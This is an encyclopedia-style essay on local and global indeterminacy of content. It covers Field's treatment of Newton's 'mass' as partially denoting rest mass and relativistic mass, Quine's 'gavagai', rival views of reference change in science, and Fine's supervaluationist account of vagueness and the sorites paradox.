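# Local and global indeterminacy of content in human concepts

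## What local and global indeterminacy of content are

The content of a word, concept or thought is what it is about, or what it represents as being so. Content is indeterminate when no fact settles what it is. Most philosophers of language accept that content is sometimes indeterminate, but they disagree about how widespread indeterminacy is. The two standard examples in this dispute are "mass" in Newton's physics and "rabbit" in ordinary speech.

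Newtonian mechanics includes the claims that a body's momentum equals its mass times its velocity and that its mass is the same in every frame of reference, that is, for observers in any state of motion. In relativity theory, no single quantity satisfies both claims. Relativistic mass satisfies the first, and proper mass (also known as rest mass) satisfies the second. Eklund (2013), in *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, follows Hartry Field's 1973 argument that Newton's word for mass was indeterminate between the two quantities or, in Field's terms, partially denoted each. It seems wrong to say that the word referred to nothing, because each quantity approximately satisfies what Newtonians said about mass.

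In 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and brief time-slices of a rabbit. Quine held that nothing settles whether "gavagai" is true of the rabbits, the parts or the time-slices. He held the same about our own word "rabbit" and, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, about "any linguistic expression".

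These two kinds of indeterminacy seem very different. The Newtonians had a false theory, with one quantity where there are really two, and physicists could fix the problem by giving each quantity its own name. Quine's example does not depend on a mistake about rabbits, and a new word would not help. If his argument is sound, it applies to any new word too, including "proper mass".

### Concepts, reference and extension

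A concept is a component of thoughts. The thought that lead is heavy and the thought that gold is heavy share a component, which English speakers express with the word "heavy". Quine and Field wrote mainly about words, and their subject is usually called semantic indeterminacy. Eklund grants that "representational indeterminacy" would arguably be the better label, since things other than words can be vague.

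Reference is the relation between a word or concept and what it stands for, as "London" stands for London. The extension of a general term is everything the term is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is (if common sense is right) all the rabbits. Some philosophers use "content" for something finer-grained than either. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar treats the content of a thought as a matter of how the thinker conceives of things, and two people can think of the same city in quite different ways. The arguments about "mass" and "rabbit" concern what a thought is about, however the thinker conceives of it.

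*The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) starts from whole sentences to explain why we should suppose that individual words refer. "Billy runs" and "Billy walks" are true in different situations, but Billy is doing something in all of them. If "Billy runs" had been true exactly when Maxwell runs, we would expect "Billy walks" to have been true exactly when Maxwell walks. The natural explanation is that "Billy" refers to someone and makes the same contribution to every sentence in which it occurs. But if we posit reference because it explains when sentences are true, and two assignments of referents explain that equally well, it is not obvious what else could determine which is correct.

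### No fact, or a fact out of reach

A question is indeterminate when it has no correct answer. This is easy to confuse with ignorance. If one of the possible answers is correct but the evidence doesn't settle which, the evidence only underdetermines the question.

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field distinguishes indeterminacy from ignorance. Physics may imply that nobody could ever find out certain details of the interior of a black hole, yet those details exist. Now suppose we know all about the income, assets and debts of Joe, who is moderately well off, and about the economy he lives in. We may still be unable to say whether he is rich, and it would be odd to conclude that some further fact about richness is hidden from us. McGee (2005) makes the same point in *Two Conceptions of Truth?* with an omniscient God, who knows exactly what Clare owns and how every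 English speaker uses the word "poor". If Clare is a borderline case, all that knowledge may still not settle whether she is poor.

Timothy Williamson disagrees. He holds that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover, so Joe either is rich or is not, but we cannot tell which. Field calls this position "beyond belief". Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, says more mildly that it is meticulously argued but not widely accepted. If Williamson is right, even the modest cases of indeterminacy disappear, probably including "mass".

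Conflicting evidence does not by itself establish indeterminacy. As McGee points out, if different procedures for measuring "mass" had merely given different results, there could still have been a single quantity that people often mismeasured. Einstein concluded that there were two quantities by developing a theory in which each played a role.

Indeterminacy of content concerns what a word or concept stands for, and is distinct from indeterminacy in the world itself. Some philosophers think the world is unsettled in places, for instance about the future or in quantum physics. Eklund is open to that view but distinguishes such cases from ones like "mass", where the two quantities are definite and the only thing unsettled is which of them the word stood for.

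### Local and global

Indeterminacy of content is local if it affects only some terms or cases, and global if it affects every referring term, even those that seem clear.

Vagueness makes the phrase "or some cases" necessary. McGee finds it hard to think of even one predicate outside mathematics that has no actual or possible borderline cases, so vagueness would be nearly global if we just counted the words it affects. But a man with a full head of hair is determinately not bald, whatever we say about his thinning neighbour. Field gives an example of the same pattern from before Newton, when people did not distinguish mass from weight. If an object on the moon has more mass but less weight than one on the earth, there is no fact as to whether it is "heavier" in the old sense of the word, but if it has more of both, it is determinately heavier.

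Quine's thesis applies even to the clearest cases, such as an ordinary rabbit on a lawn. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, states the conclusion as there being no facts of the matter about what singular terms designate or what predicates apply to. Michael Devitt's entry *Reference* (1998) in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several general attacks on reference, including Quine's, and then introduces Field's claim about "mass" with the words "less sweepingly".

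### Scope, distance and truth-value

The contrast between "mass" and "rabbit" conflates three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The phrase "less sweepingly" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a difference of amount.

One is scope: how many terms, and how many of their applications, does the indeterminacy affect?

Cases of indeterminacy also differ in how far apart the possible referents of a term are. Eklund (2008), in *Deconstructing Ontological Vagueness*, calls the things between which a term is indeterminate "candidate-referents". This notion of distance is loose. Proper mass and relativistic mass are both magnitudes of the same body, and they are equal when the body is at rest. For a car at thirty metres per second they differ by about five parts in a thousand trillion, but for a proton in a large accelerator the relativistic mass is thousands of times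 the proper mass. The possible boundaries for "bald" are a few hairs apart. Rabbits and rabbit parts occupy the same space, but they are different sorts of thing, and a rabbit has many parts. The candidates are even farther apart in the arguments that Williams examines under the name "radical inscrutability", which purport to show that there is no fact as to whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. Williams does not apply this name to Quine's rabbit.

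Bergman thinks that whether indeterminacy does harm depends on whether there is a limit to how far apart the possible contents can be. His main example is a frog. When something small and dark flies past, the frog goes into an inner state that makes it shoot out its tongue. The state might represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing, and Bergman sees no fact that settles which. But the list is short, and it does not include airgun pellets or distant helicopters. He contrasts this with a problem that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose that to mean something by a word is to go on using it as before. Any new use is "the same" as the past uses in some respect, much as some curve passes through any set of points, so past use rules out nothing. Unlimited indeterminacy would destroy meaning altogether, whereas people communicate quite well with "bald", because its indeterminacy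 is limited.

The remaining question is whether the choice of candidate affects truth. Words do not get their referents one at a time, so the question is best asked about a whole language. An acceptable interpretation assigns referents to all the terms of a language and fits every fact that fixes meaning. McGee holds that speakers' practices single out a family of acceptable interpretations rather than a unique one, and supervaluationists define truth by reference to the whole family. The question is then whether any sentence is true on one acceptable interpretation and false on another.

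Some sentences containing "mass" or "bald" change truth value depending on which candidate content we give the word. According to Quine, no sentence containing "rabbit" does, provided that we also reinterpret the neighbouring vocabulary to match. For example, if "rabbit" is true of rabbit parts, "is the same as" has to mean something like "belongs to the same animal as".

| Word | Scope | Distance between candidates | Does any sentence change its truth-value? |
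|---|---|---|---|
| "mass" (Newton) | One term of a false theory, and what depends on it | Small at everyday speeds, large near the speed of light | Yes: "mass is the same in every frame" is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass |
| "bald" | Borderline heads only, though most predicates have borderline cases | Small: boundaries a few hairs apart | Yes: "Harry is bald", if Harry is a borderline case |
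| "rabbit" (Quine) | Every referring term | Larger: animals, parts of animals, time-slices of animals | No, if the rest of the language changes to match |

An indeterminacy can have narrow scope and still have no effect on truth-value, though the table might suggest otherwise. Field takes an example from Robert Brandom. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i. Imagine a community of English speakers, cut off from the rest of us, who develop the theory of complex numbers and write the two roots as "/" and "\\". The two roots are structurally identical, so replacing "i" with "−i" throughout any mathematical sentence leaves its truth-value unchanged. There therefore seems to be no fact about which of their symbols matches which of ours, nor, Field argues, about which root our own "i" picks out. This indeterminacy has a very narrow scope, but it resembles Quine's in that it doesn't change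 the truth-value of any mathematical sentence of either community.

The resemblance is limited, because adding the symbol "/" to our own language lets us write the sentence "/ = i", which has no determinate truth-value. Whether an indeterminacy affects truth-values therefore depends partly on which sentences the language contains.

### What the dispute is about

Many philosophers take it for granted that our thoughts have determinate content, and expect any theory of the mind to explain how. The clearest examples are believers in phenomenal intentionality, the content that a mental state has because of what it is like to be in it. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes it, conscious states constitute some contentful states, and the rest are importantly related to conscious ones. Pautz's *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* opens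 with a sentence by George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson: "Fortunately for the determinate character of intentional content, content determinacy is fixed phenomenally." Here the three philosophers treat determinacy as given and say only what fixes it. Supporters count this explanation as an advantage over rival theories that derive content from a thinker's relations to the world. White argues on their side in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, but admits that such claims have so far been "largely programmatic".

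McGee notes that before relativity, "mass", a local case of indeterminacy, seemed univocal to those who used the word. They had no sense of hesitating between two quantities. If a concept can seem that clear and still lack a determinate content, then seeming clear is at best a fallible sign of determinacy.

The defender may hesitate to admit even a few exceptions because more could follow. Once the case of "mass" shows that a thinker's confidence does not guarantee a determinate referent, a Quinean can ask what does guarantee one for "rabbit", and the defender may be able to cite only confidence again. Bergman says that philosophers who derive content from evolutionary history similarly fear that indeterminacy in the frog will spread to human beliefs. He thinks the fear is groundless because human beliefs, unlike the frog's state, take part in inference.

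Williamson holds that vague language involves only ignorance, not indeterminacy. According to Field, Stephen Leeds accepts indeterminacy in the terms of earlier theories but thinks it makes no sense to ascribe it to the terms of our own. Field replies that our present physics may also be false in ways nobody has noticed, in which case some of its terms may be indeterminate, as "mass" was. Graham, Horgan and Tienson hold that conscious experience makes the content of thought determinate, but Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that experience fixes any content beyond that of perception, if it fixes even that. Quine and Donald Davidson accept global indeterminacy, which Davidson regards as a discovery about reference. Others say that anyone who accepts the local cases has no principled way to reject Quine's global indeterminacy. Against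 them, Eklund thinks there is at least an initial case for treating Quine's indeterminacy and that of "mass" as different kinds, so that accepting one would leave the other an open question.

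## What Newton's word "mass" referred to

In the 1960s Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend persuaded many philosophers that when a scientific theory changes, the meanings of its words change too. If they were right, it was hard to see how to compare an old theory with its successor, since the two might be about different things. Field's argument about "mass", from *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), is part of this debate.

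### The argument from relativity

The argument depends on two Newtonian principles, that momentum is mass times velocity (the momentum principle) and that mass is the same in every frame (the invariance principle).

In relativity, a body with rest mass m₀ has a relativistic mass m that depends on its speed v in the frame we choose:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light. The body's momentum is m₀v / √(1 − v²/c²), which is m times v. So relativistic mass satisfies the momentum principle, and rest mass does not. But only rest mass is invariant, because relativistic mass depends on the body's speed, and observers moving relative to one another assign the body different speeds.

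Suppose a body with a rest mass of 2 kg flies past us at 0.6c. Then √(1 − v²/c²) = √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, and the relativistic mass is 2/0.8 = 2.5 kg. Its momentum is 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5, in units of kilograms times the speed of light. If we multiply its velocity by its rest mass instead, we get 1.2, which is a fifth too low. For an observer travelling alongside the body, both masses are 2 kg.

No other quantity could have satisfied both principles, because anything that satisfies the momentum principle must equal momentum divided by velocity, and that ratio varies from frame to frame.

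### Three answers that Field rejects

Neither the principles Newtonians held nor the measurements they made seem to settle whether "mass" referred to rest mass or relativistic mass. If it referred to rest mass, Newtonians were right about invariance and wrong about momentum, and if it referred to relativistic mass, the reverse. They relied on both principles and had no reason to rank them. They also couldn't tell the two quantities apart by measurement, because the two were practically equal at the speeds they dealt with.

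One could also say that "mass" referred to nothing, like "phlogiston", the supposed substance that burning things give off, since nothing fits everything Newtonians believed about mass. But then no Newtonian ever said anything true in ascribing a mass to something, or in saying that the Sun has more mass than the Earth. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field calls the corresponding result for an older word, "heavier than", "hard to swallow", and it is at least as hard to accept for "mass".

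The remaining answer is that "mass" referred to some third thing. One can easily invent a candidate, such as the average of rest mass and relativistic mass. For the body above, this average is 2.25 kg, but it varies with the frame and gives the wrong momentum, so it satisfies neither principle. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, would exclude it anyway, because he allows only natural properties and kinds as referents for theoretical terms.

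A less artificial possibility comes from Einstein's 1905 paper, which contained two further masses, longitudinal and transverse, as Petkov notes in *On Relativistic Mass*. Longitudinal mass is force divided by acceleration when the force acts along the line of motion, and for our body it is about 3.9 kg. It satisfies "force equals mass times acceleration", but only for forces in that direction. This might be a reason to add it to the list of candidates, but it is hardly a reason to think that Newtonians had been talking about longitudinal mass.

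Saying that "mass" referred to Newtonian mass, a quantity that satisfies both principles by definition, has the same problem as saying that it referred to nothing. If relativity is correct, no body has such a quantity, so it would be false that any body has a mass of more than 1 kg.

### Partial denotation and truth

Field's answer is that "mass" partially denoted both quantities. A term partially denotes several things when each is as good a referent for it as any other and it determinately denotes none of them. Ordinary denotation is the special case in which a term partially denotes only one thing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this relation "partially referring".

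This would be of little use if it didn't tell us which Newtonian sentences were true. Field's rule is to go through the candidates in turn. Choose one thing that the term partially denotes, assign it to the term wherever it occurs in the sentence, and work out whether the sentence is true. Then do the same with each of the others. The sentence is true if it is true on every assignment and false if it is false on every assignment. Otherwise it is neither. (This is an instance of supervaluationism, which philosophers apply mainly to vague words.)

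The table applies the rule to the body moving at 0.6c.

| Sentence | If "mass" is rest mass (2 kg) | If "mass" is relativistic mass (2.5 kg) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its mass exceeds 1 kg | True | True | True |
| Its mass exceeds 2.2 kg | False | True | Neither |
| Its mass exceeds 3 kg | False | False | False |
| Its momentum is its mass times its velocity | False | True | Neither |
| Its mass is the same in every frame | True | False | Neither |
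| Its momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same in every frame | False | False | False |

The last row looks odd because we expect a false conjunction to have a false conjunct, and here neither conjunct is false. The conjunction is false because the rule requires "mass" to have the same assignment throughout the sentence. If "mass" could stand for relativistic mass in the first half and rest mass in the second, the conjunction would be true, and Newton would have been right. Field's result seems better, since it makes Newtonian mechanics false but leaves it indeterminate which of the two principles is false.

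The table also assumes that relativistic mass is relative to our frame. Newtonians mentioned no frame when they gave a body's mass, so there might be a separate candidate for each frame. Under the rule, no upper limit on any body's mass would then be determinately correct, because there is always some frame in which the body moves fast enough for its relativistic mass to exceed 3 kg, or even a million tonnes. To avoid this, Field's view needs the speaker's situation to supply a frame. This seems reasonable, since people usually weigh things in a laboratory or on the Earth.

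With that restriction, the indeterminacy hardly affects the particular measurements that Newtonians made. At low speeds, relativistic mass exceeds rest mass by a fraction of roughly v²/2c². Mercury, the fastest planet, travels at about 47 kilometres a second, which makes the fraction about one part in a hundred million. For a 2 kg object at that speed, the two masses differ by about 25 micrograms. "Its mass exceeds x" lacks a truth-value only when x falls between the two, and nobody in Newton's day could have weighed a 2 kg object that precisely.

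If we read the principle that momentum is mass times velocity as an exact claim, it is indeterminate at every speed, because rest mass times velocity is less than momentum for anything that moves. But if the principle only has to hold to within one part in a million, it is true of every planet, whether "mass" refers to rest mass or relativistic mass.

### "Heavier than", and the terms of current physics

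Field's example of "heavier than" has the same structure. He points out in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* that people before Newton used the phrase almost only about objects at the earth's surface, where more massive things weigh more. He allows that some of their remarks may have fit mass better and others weight, but he supposes that the two kinds of remarks were about equally important.

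A 30 kg rock on the moon weighs about as much as a 5 kg rock on the earth, so there is no fact about whether it is heavier, in the old sense, than a 10 kg rock on the earth. Field notes that this also affects singular terms. "The heavier of the two rocks" has no determinate referent, although both rocks are in plain view and neither is itself indeterminate.

Newton in effect discovered that "heavier than" was indeterminate, and he resolved this by distinguishing mass from weight. Einstein then in effect discovered that "more massive than" was indeterminate too. Field thinks current physics may contain another case. General relativity uses a quantity called the Ricci tensor to describe the curvature of spacetime. Physicists generally believe that such quantities make no physical sense at small enough scales and that a quantum theory of gravity will replace them. They still use these quantities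 because they don't yet know what the replacements will be. Field thinks it unlikely either that "the Ricci tensor" straightforwardly refers or that it refers to nothing.

The evidence is weaker for "Ricci tensor" than for "mass", because nobody can yet say what the candidate referents are. For "mass", we can write down both quantities and check which principles hold of each. The Ricci tensor belongs to a theory that physicists expect to fail in a certain region, but it could fail in many ways. Its replacement might contain a single quantity that deserves the old name, or none.

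### Whether "mass" meant rest mass all along

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977 that Newton's word referred to rest mass. Present usage might seem to support them, because physicists who now say "mass" without qualification nearly always mean rest mass, and many don't speak of relativistic mass at all. Petkov discusses a letter in which Einstein wrote that it is not proper to speak of the mass m/√(1 − v²/c²) of a moving body. Petkov also complains that a common English translation of the letter contains phrases that are not in the German.

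But this shows only what physicists decided after 1905. Einstein himself defined masses that vary with speed before he gave up the idea, and textbooks taught relativistic mass for decades. If Newtonian usage had already settled that "mass" meant rest mass, these physicists were misusing a familiar word, which is possible but not very plausible. It is more natural to say that the old usage left the choice open and physicists eventually made it.

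A better argument for rest mass depends on what "velocity" means. In relativity a moving clock runs slow, so we can divide the distance a body travels by the time that passes on our clocks or by the time that passes on a clock the body carries. At 0.6c the body's clock runs at 0.8 of the rate of ours, so the body covers 0.75c per second of its own time. Multiplying this by the rest mass of 2 kg gives 1.5, which is the right momentum. So if "velocity" means distance divided by the body's own time, rest mass satisfies both of the principles that Field's argument began with. Physicists standardly write momentum this way when they treat space and time together as four-dimensional.

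A defender of Field can answer that the proposed interpretation of "velocity" is not what Newtonians meant, because astronomers timed the planets by clocks on earth. The proposal makes "mass" determinate only by choosing an interpretation of "velocity" that fits Newtonian practice less well. That interpretation may still fit well enough to count as a candidate, since Newtonians thought there was only one time to measure. In that case "velocity" was indeterminate as well, and the conjunction in the last row of the table is true on one acceptable interpretation and false on others. Field would have to say that the conjunction is neither true nor false, but this would not make "mass" determinate.

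Rest mass also violates a principle that Newtonians took for granted, that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. If two of our 2 kg bodies fly apart, each at 0.6c, the rest mass of the pair as a single system is 5 kg, because the energy of their motion contributes to it. Relativistic mass satisfies the principle, since each body has a relativistic mass of 2.5 kg and the pair has 5 kg. Newtonians also believed that mass was conserved. When bodies collide and stick together, their total relativistic mass stays the same, but for a similar reason the sum of their rest masses does not. So relativistic mass satisfies some central principles, and rest mass satisfies others.

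Rest mass may still be the better candidate overall. If so, whether Earman and Fine are right depends on how much better a candidate has to be before a word determinately refers to it, and it is hard to see how to settle that. In any case, they object to only one example. To remove indeterminacy from the history of physics, they would also need to show that "heavier than" was determinate, and Field's claim that the evidence is evenly balanced is harder to dispute in that case.

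### Kuhn on translation

Kuhn thought that Newton's concept had no equivalent in Einstein's physics. He pointed out that Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einsteinian mass is convertible with energy. The two can be measured in the same way only at low relative speeds, and even then, he said, we must not conceive of them as the same. McDowell (2025) describes the usual reading, on which Kuhn's claim followed from the view that a theoretical term's meaning consists entirely of its definition and its connections with other theoretical terms. On that view, once the definition has changed, a term in a new theory cannot be about the same thing as before, even if it is spelled the same.

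In the 1970s many philosophers responded with a causal theory of reference. As Papineau explains it, somebody names a thing, or a sample of a kind of thing, and later speakers who use the name refer to whatever was present on that occasion, however mistaken their beliefs about it. On this view, a change of theory doesn't change what the name refers to.

But the causal theory doesn't help with "mass". Suppose somebody had introduced the word by pointing to a lump of lead on a balance and saying "mass is what this has two pounds of". The lead was lying still, so its rest mass and relativistic mass were equal, and the occasion doesn't determine which one the speaker was naming. We have to return to what the speaker believed about mass, including the two principles. Papineau has other doubts about the causal theory. For instance, it threatens to give "phlogiston" a referent, because deoxygenated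 gas was around when people used the word.

Field can accept part of what Kuhn said. If "mass" partially denoted two quantities, neither "rest mass" nor "relativistic mass" is an exact translation of it, and no other phrase in relativistic physics determinately refers to what it referred to. But we can still compare the theories, because we can evaluate Newtonian sentences from the standpoint of relativity without translating "mass", as in the table above. Kuhn could reply that this evaluation leaves out how Newtonians conceived of mass. That is true, but then the dispute is about a finer-grained kind of content than reference, and Field may be right about reference either way.

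### Kitcher on different uses of one word

Philip Kitcher suggested asking what a word refers to on each occasion of use. His best-known example is "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's phrase for what he thought was air with the phlogiston removed. There is no phlogiston, so when that description determined the referent, the phrase referred to nothing. But on other occasions Priestley was referring to the gas he had collected, which was oxygen. Kitcher called the collection of ways in which an expression's uses get their referents its reference potential. Kitcher (1982) used this notion in a general account of conceptual change in science, illustrated with the history of the gene.

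If we apply this to "mass", we might say that a Newtonian referred to relativistic mass when calculating a momentum, and to rest mass when comparing results from a ship and from the shore. Each use would then have a determinate referent, and only the word considered apart from its uses would be indeterminate.

There has to be some way of telling which uses refer to what, and Kitcher's critics have doubted that there is one even for Priestley. The problem seems worse for "mass". Most uses occur in remarks like "the mass of this stone is 2 kg", which have no special connection with either principle. Newtonians also used both principles in the same piece of reasoning. A physicist may find a body's mass from its momentum and velocity in one frame, assume that the mass is the same in another, and calculate the momentum there. This argument is valid, though its premises are not all true. If "mass"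 referred to relativistic mass at the beginning and to rest mass in the middle, the physicist would be equivocating and the argument would be invalid. Field's rule avoids this result, because each assignment gives "mass" the same referent throughout and makes one of the premises false.

Kitcher's proposal seems more promising for Priestley's phrase, since we can at least imagine him pointing to a jar of gas on one occasion and explaining the phlogiston theory on another.

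### Papineau on imprecise definitions

Field's argument might suggest that every theoretical term has an indeterminate reference. Scientists seldom say which of their assumptions about a thing are part of the definition of its name, and Quine argued that no sharp line separates those assumptions from the rest. Papineau agrees that there is no sharp line but thinks that this does not usually matter.

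Papineau starts from an account of definition due to Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, on which a theoretical term refers to whatever uniquely plays the role that certain assumptions describe. "Atom", for example, might refer to whatever things are the smallest parts of matter separable by chemical means, differ from element to element, and combine in simple whole-number ratios. He then divides the assumptions that people accept about a term into three groups: those that definitely belong to the definition, those that definitely do not, and those that fall into neither group. For instance, it may be indeterminate whether having a nucleus is part of the definition of "atom".

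The imprecision is harmless if the assumptions that definitely belong to the definition single out one thing, and that thing also satisfies the assumptions that might belong to it. For example, atoms have nuclei, so "atom" refers to the same things whether or not we include nuclei in its definition, and we don't need to decide. A word can therefore have a determinate referent even if its definition is indeterminate, so we can't infer from a loose definition that we don't know what we are talking about.

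There are two ways the assumptions behind a term can fail to settle what it refers to. The definite assumptions may be too weak and fit more than one thing. According to Papineau, this happened with "gene", because various kinds of stretches of DNA satisfy the undisputed criteria, and with "mass", because rest mass and relativistic mass both satisfy the Newtonian definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter. Or the definite and doubtful assumptions may together be too strong and fit nothing. People used to assume that a straight line was both the shortest path between two points and Euclidean. When physicists found that the shortest paths in physical space are not Euclidean, no fact settled whether they had discovered that straight lines don't exist or that straight lines are not what everyone had thought.

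Papineau gives the definition of "mass" as an example of one that is too weak, but it also seems to be too strong. Suppose that the momentum and invariance principles are both among the doubtful assumptions. Then one permissible way of making the definition precise includes them both, and nothing satisfies the result. In that case it was indeterminate not only which quantity "mass" referred to but whether it referred to anything. Papineau counts simple sentences that contain an empty term as false, so "its mass exceeds 1 kg" would be false on this way of making the definition precise and true on others, and would no longer be determinately true. To avoid this, Field needs a reason to exclude the option on which "mass" is empty. Perhaps it is enough that this option makes nonsense of nearly everything Newtonians achieved with the word, while either of the two quantities makes sense of most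 of it.

Scientists can remedy these defects by tightening the definition, but Papineau doubts that anything makes one way of doing so correct. People once wrongly thought that heat and electricity were both fluids that flow between bodies. We now say that caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, does not exist, but that electricity does exist and is not a fluid. Papineau suspects that this difference had less to do with the evidence than with whether scientists wanted to be seen as continuing a tradition, and so kept its word, or wanted to break with it, and so declared that there was no such thing.

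## Vague concepts and how supervaluationism treats them

"Mass" was indeterminate because Newton's theory was false, but "bald" is indeterminate even though its use depends on no false theory. We know what hair is and could count the hairs on a man's head, but for some men we still couldn't say whether they are bald. Philosophers call these men borderline cases, and they call a word vague if it has borderline cases or could have them. The definition includes "or could have them" because, as Fine (1975) points out in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, "bald" would be just as vague if every man had either a full head of hair or none at all.

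A vague word differs from an ambiguous one, such as "bank", which has two separate meanings. It also differs from a general phrase, such as "greater than 15", which applies to infinitely many numbers but never leaves any doubt about which ones.

### The sorites paradox

Tradition credits Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, with an argument that seems to turn vagueness into a contradiction:

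1. A man with no hairs on his head is bald.
2. For any number n, if a man with n hairs is bald, then a man with n + 1 hairs is bald.
3. So a man with 100,000 hairs is bald.

We reach the conclusion by applying the second premise 100,000 times, first to 0, then to 1, and so on. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because in another version someone removes grains from a heap one at a time. Both premises look true and the reasoning is elementary, but the conclusion is false, since a man with 100,000 hairs has a full head of hair.

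Denying the second premise is the obvious response, but it seems to imply that there is some number n such that a man with n hairs is bald and a man with one more hair is not, which hardly anyone believes.

### Truth on every sharpening

Fine illustrates his account with an invented predicate, "nice1". A number is nice1 if it is greater than 15 and not nice1 if it is less than 13. The definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. We could complete it by deciding each of these three numbers either way, which gives eight possible completions. Each completion is a sharpening (Fine's word is "precisification"). A sharpening adds to the meaning of the word without changing what the word already meant, so no sharpening makes 12 nice1.

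The rule for truth is the one Field used for "mass", with acceptable sharpenings in place of the two quantities. A sentence has a truth-value only if every sharpening gives it the same one. "16 is nice1" is true on all eight sharpenings, and "12 is nice1" is false on all eight. "14 is nice1" is true on four and false on four, so it is neither true nor false. Fine supports this last result by arguing that making a word more precise should not turn a true sentence false or a false one true. Since one sharpening makes "14 is nice1" true and another makes it false, it cannot have been either before.

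Supervaluationists treat "bald" in the same way. Suppose for simplicity that only the number of hairs matters, and that "bald" has just three acceptable sharpenings, on which a man is bald if he has fewer than 10,000, 15,000 or 20,000 hairs respectively. Harry has 17,000 hairs and James has 12,000.

| Sentence | Fewer than 10,000 | Fewer than 15,000 | Fewer than 20,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
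| Harry is bald | False | False | True | Neither |
| Harry is not bald | True | True | False | Neither |
| Harry is bald or Harry is not bald | True | True | True | True |
| If Harry is bald, so is James | True | True | True | True |
| If James is bald, so is Harry | True | False | True | Neither |
| For some n, a man with n hairs is bald and a man with n + 1 is not | True (n = 9,999) | True (n = 14,999) | True (n = 19,999) | True |

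"Harry is bald or Harry is not bald" is true because each sharpening makes one of its halves true, though not always the same half. The last row gives the supervaluationist's answer to the sorites. Every sharpening draws a line somewhere, so the second premise of the paradox is false. But we can't truly say of any number that the line falls there, because different sharpenings put it in different places. Fine thinks this shifting is part of why we are tempted to accept the premise. He suggests that the rest of the temptation has nothing to do with vagueness, since any particular cut-off looks arbitrary, just as it is hard to believe that one more straw could break a camel's back.

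Many people find it incredible that "Harry is bald or Harry is not bald" could be true when neither half is. Fine says it would be perverse to deny the force of this objection, but he thinks it equivocates on "true". If "true" means true on one particular sharpening, a true "or" sentence always has a true half, but no sentence lacks a truth-value. If it means true on every sharpening, some sentences lack truth-values, but a true "or" sentence may have no true half.

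Fine compares vague sentences with the ambiguous sentence "John went to the bank", said when John has gone fishing. "Either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever kind of bank we mean, although each half is false on one of the two readings. But we can ask the speaker which meaning of "bank" was intended, and no similar question applies to "bald". The comparison therefore shows that the position is consistent without making it much easier to believe, and Fine admits that the result is counter-intuitive. He accepts it mainly because he sees no other way to explain how borderline sentences are connected with one another.

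### Connections between borderline sentences

A blob can be on the border between pink and red, and also be borderline small. "The blob is pink and red" is then false, because nothing can be both, but "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false. Yet each sentence joins two borderline sentences with "and". So the status of the parts does not determine the status of the whole, as it would if "borderline" were a third truth-value alongside true and false.

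Replacing three truth values with many doesn't help. Suppose that truth comes in degrees, that "the blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are each true to degree 0.5, and that an "and" sentence is only as true as its less true part. Then both of our "and" sentences are true to degree 0.5, but "the blob is pink and the blob is red" ought to be false.

Sharpenings give the right answer. Wherever we draw the line between pink and red, the blob falls on one side of it, so no sharpening makes it both. But we can draw the line between small and not small independently, so some sharpenings make it both pink and small. Fine uses the term "penumbral connections" for connections that hold on every sharpening. In another of his examples, several pretenders to a throne are all borderline cases of "rightful monarch". "All the pretenders are the rightful monarch" is false because there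 can be only one, although "is the rightful monarch" isn't false of any particular pretender.

The predicate "nice1" has few such connections. On some of its eight sharpenings, 13 is nice1 and 14 is not. If Fine had added that any number greater than a nice1 number is also nice1, only four sharpenings would remain, and "if 13 is nice1, so is 14" would become true, though it would still be open whether either number is nice1. "Bald" works like this enriched predicate, because we accept that a man with less hair than a bald man is also bald. A concept can therefore have quite a lot of content about its borderline cases without deciding them.

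Fine holds that a person who understands "red" can grasp its sharpenings all together without being able to specify any of them, much as one can understand what a precise shade is without being able to name one. This is his reply to the objection that such a person has no precise shades in mind, and so cannot be thinking about sharpenings. He calls vagueness "ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale", but thinks we understand the two differently. He likens an ambiguous sentence to several pictures printed on top of one another, and a vague sentence to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it.

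### "Definitely"

So far, nothing in the language lets us state that Harry is a borderline case. For this purpose supervaluationists use the word "definitely". "Definitely, Harry is bald" is true if "Harry is bald" holds on every acceptable sharpening, and false if it fails on even one. A borderline case of "bald" is then somebody who is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and it is simply true that Harry is one. (If Quine's global thesis is right, it becomes less clear who, if anyone, is definitely bald.)

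If "Harry is bald" is true, it holds on every sharpening, so "Harry is definitely bald" is also true, and we can validly infer the second sentence from the first. But the conditional "if Harry is bald, then he is definitely bald" is not true. On the sharpening that puts the line at 20,000 hairs, Harry is bald but not definitely bald, because the other two sharpenings exclude him. Logicians usually assume that if B follows from A, then "if A then B" is true. Supervaluationists must give up that assumption for languages that contain "definitely".

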